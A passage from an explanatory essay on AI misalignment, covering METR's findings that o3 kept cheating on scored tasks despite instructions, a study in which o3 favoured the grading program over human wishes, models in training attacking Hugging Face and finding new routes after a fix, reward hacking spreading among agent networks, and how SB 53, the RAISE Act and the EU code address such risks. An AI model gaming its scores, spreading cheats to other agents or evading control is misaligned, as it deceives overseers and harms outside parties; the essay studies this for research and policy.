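With only 20 runs for each instruction, a difference between 16 and 14 could easily be chance. An instruction might have had a small effect that METR could not detect, but none came close to stopping the cheating.

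METR also paid people for high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated in the same way. But it warns that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the timer late, and occasionally used them.

The ten answers of "no" show that o3 had enough information to recognise the cheat, which meets DeepMind's broad definition of misalignment. They are weaker evidence that the model used this information when it chose the plan, because METR asked afterwards. The model may also have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark in which 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the trick as legitimate problem-solving.

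METR changed what the model knew about people's wishes. Ward and colleagues' test would instead change the result, for example by guaranteeing full marks for an honest attempt. If the model then stopped cheating, it had probably been cheating for the score. In a similar experiment, which Rogero also describes, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained copies of o3 to hold different assumptions about what the grading program and the humans preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grading program, and it did so more as its training progressed.

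### A steady aim or a hot mess?

A system that pursues the score will keep looking for ways to raise it, while one that behaves erratically may do harm without pursuing anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures which of these a model's failures resemble. It compares repeated attempts at the same task and divides the errors into bias, which pushes every attempt in the same wrong direction, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next:

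incoherence = error from variance ÷ total error

An archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target has high bias, and one whose arrows scatter widely has high variance. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so if variance accounts for 8 of 10 units of error, incoherence is 80 per cent.

The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several experiments they were less so. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, measures against what DeepMind calls mistakes would become more important.

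The result depends on what counts as the outcome, though. An agent that tries one trick after another to raise its score could look erratic if only its methods are measured, even though its aim stays the same. The models that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had this sort of steady aim, since they found a new route after OpenAI closed the old one. Both erratic failures and failures with a steady aim probably occur, and a low average rate of deliberate cheating would not be very reassuring if the rare cases were the most damaging.

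### When cheating spreads

The models that attacked Hugging Face were working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents influence one another, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered his plans before running the experiments, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to cheat on new tasks.

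Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Suppose each agent in such a network has an independent 2 per cent chance of cheating before it has seen anyone else do so. Then

chance that at least one starts = 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4 per cent

On average about five would start, so a developer who found and repaired one would hardly change what happened next. This fits DeepMind's definition of a structural risk, a risk that changing one system would not prevent, even though every agent may belong to the same company.

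That complicates the grid's distinction between few and many actors, which depends on counting people. A company with 500 employees and a million agents is a small group by that count, so its disasters would be unseen or accident risks. Yet the agents might behave more like a crowd, copying one another until a rare fault becomes common. Counting each agent as an actor would also mislead, because they may all be copies of one model that the company can retrain or switch off with a single decision.

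Individual blame can also be small when many people cause a harm together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure a person's blameworthiness for a harm partly by how much less likely the person could have made it by acting differently. In their example, a group of fishermen destroys a fishery. If each rightly expects the others to overfish whatever he does, each has little blame by this measure, although as a group they could have saved the fish. The agents in a network resemble the individual fishermen, since removing any one of them makes little difference. Their developer is more like the whole group because it could have changed them all.

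### What current rules ask

Legislators have mostly put the duty on the developer, but their rules still refer to foresight and intention.

| Rule | Foreseeability | Intention | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covers "foreseeable and material" catastrophic risks | Includes acts by an AI system that would be murder or theft if a human did them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, close to California's | As amended, close to California's | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
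| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Supports a law that covers "reasonably foreseeable" serious effects | Asks developers to consider whether a model's behaviour departs from human intent | Published in July 2025; voluntary |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies if a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. In one kind, a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, which would usually be misuse. In another, a model evades the control of its developer or user, which sounds like misalignment. The list also includes cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, provided the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

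Murder and theft are hard to apply to a machine because they depend partly on the offender's state of mind. An agent that moves money out of a customer's account might have misread an instruction, or might be collecting funds for its own aims. A regulator could look for signs of intention, as Ward and colleagues do, or presume it, as Ayres and Balkin suggest. The simplest approach is probably to ignore the agent's state of mind when deciding whether the developer must plan for such a loss, and to investigate it when deciding how to fix the problem.

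The RAISE Act originally dealt with intention more explicitly. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered unsupervised AI conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. It also held a developer responsible for what other people did with its model only if their conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of the developer's activities and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law.

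Companies can choose to follow the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The code lists loss of control as a risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code must also consider a model's tendencies, including whether it might collude with other AI systems, so the code could cover the kind of spreading that Vaid found.

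The rules refer to what is foreseeable, which makes it harder for a company to protect itself by not looking for dangers. What a careful developer could foresee also changes as evidence comes out. Before July 2026, a company might have argued that nobody could expect models in training to attack another business. A company whose models did so today would have a much weaker case, even if its engineers had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face.
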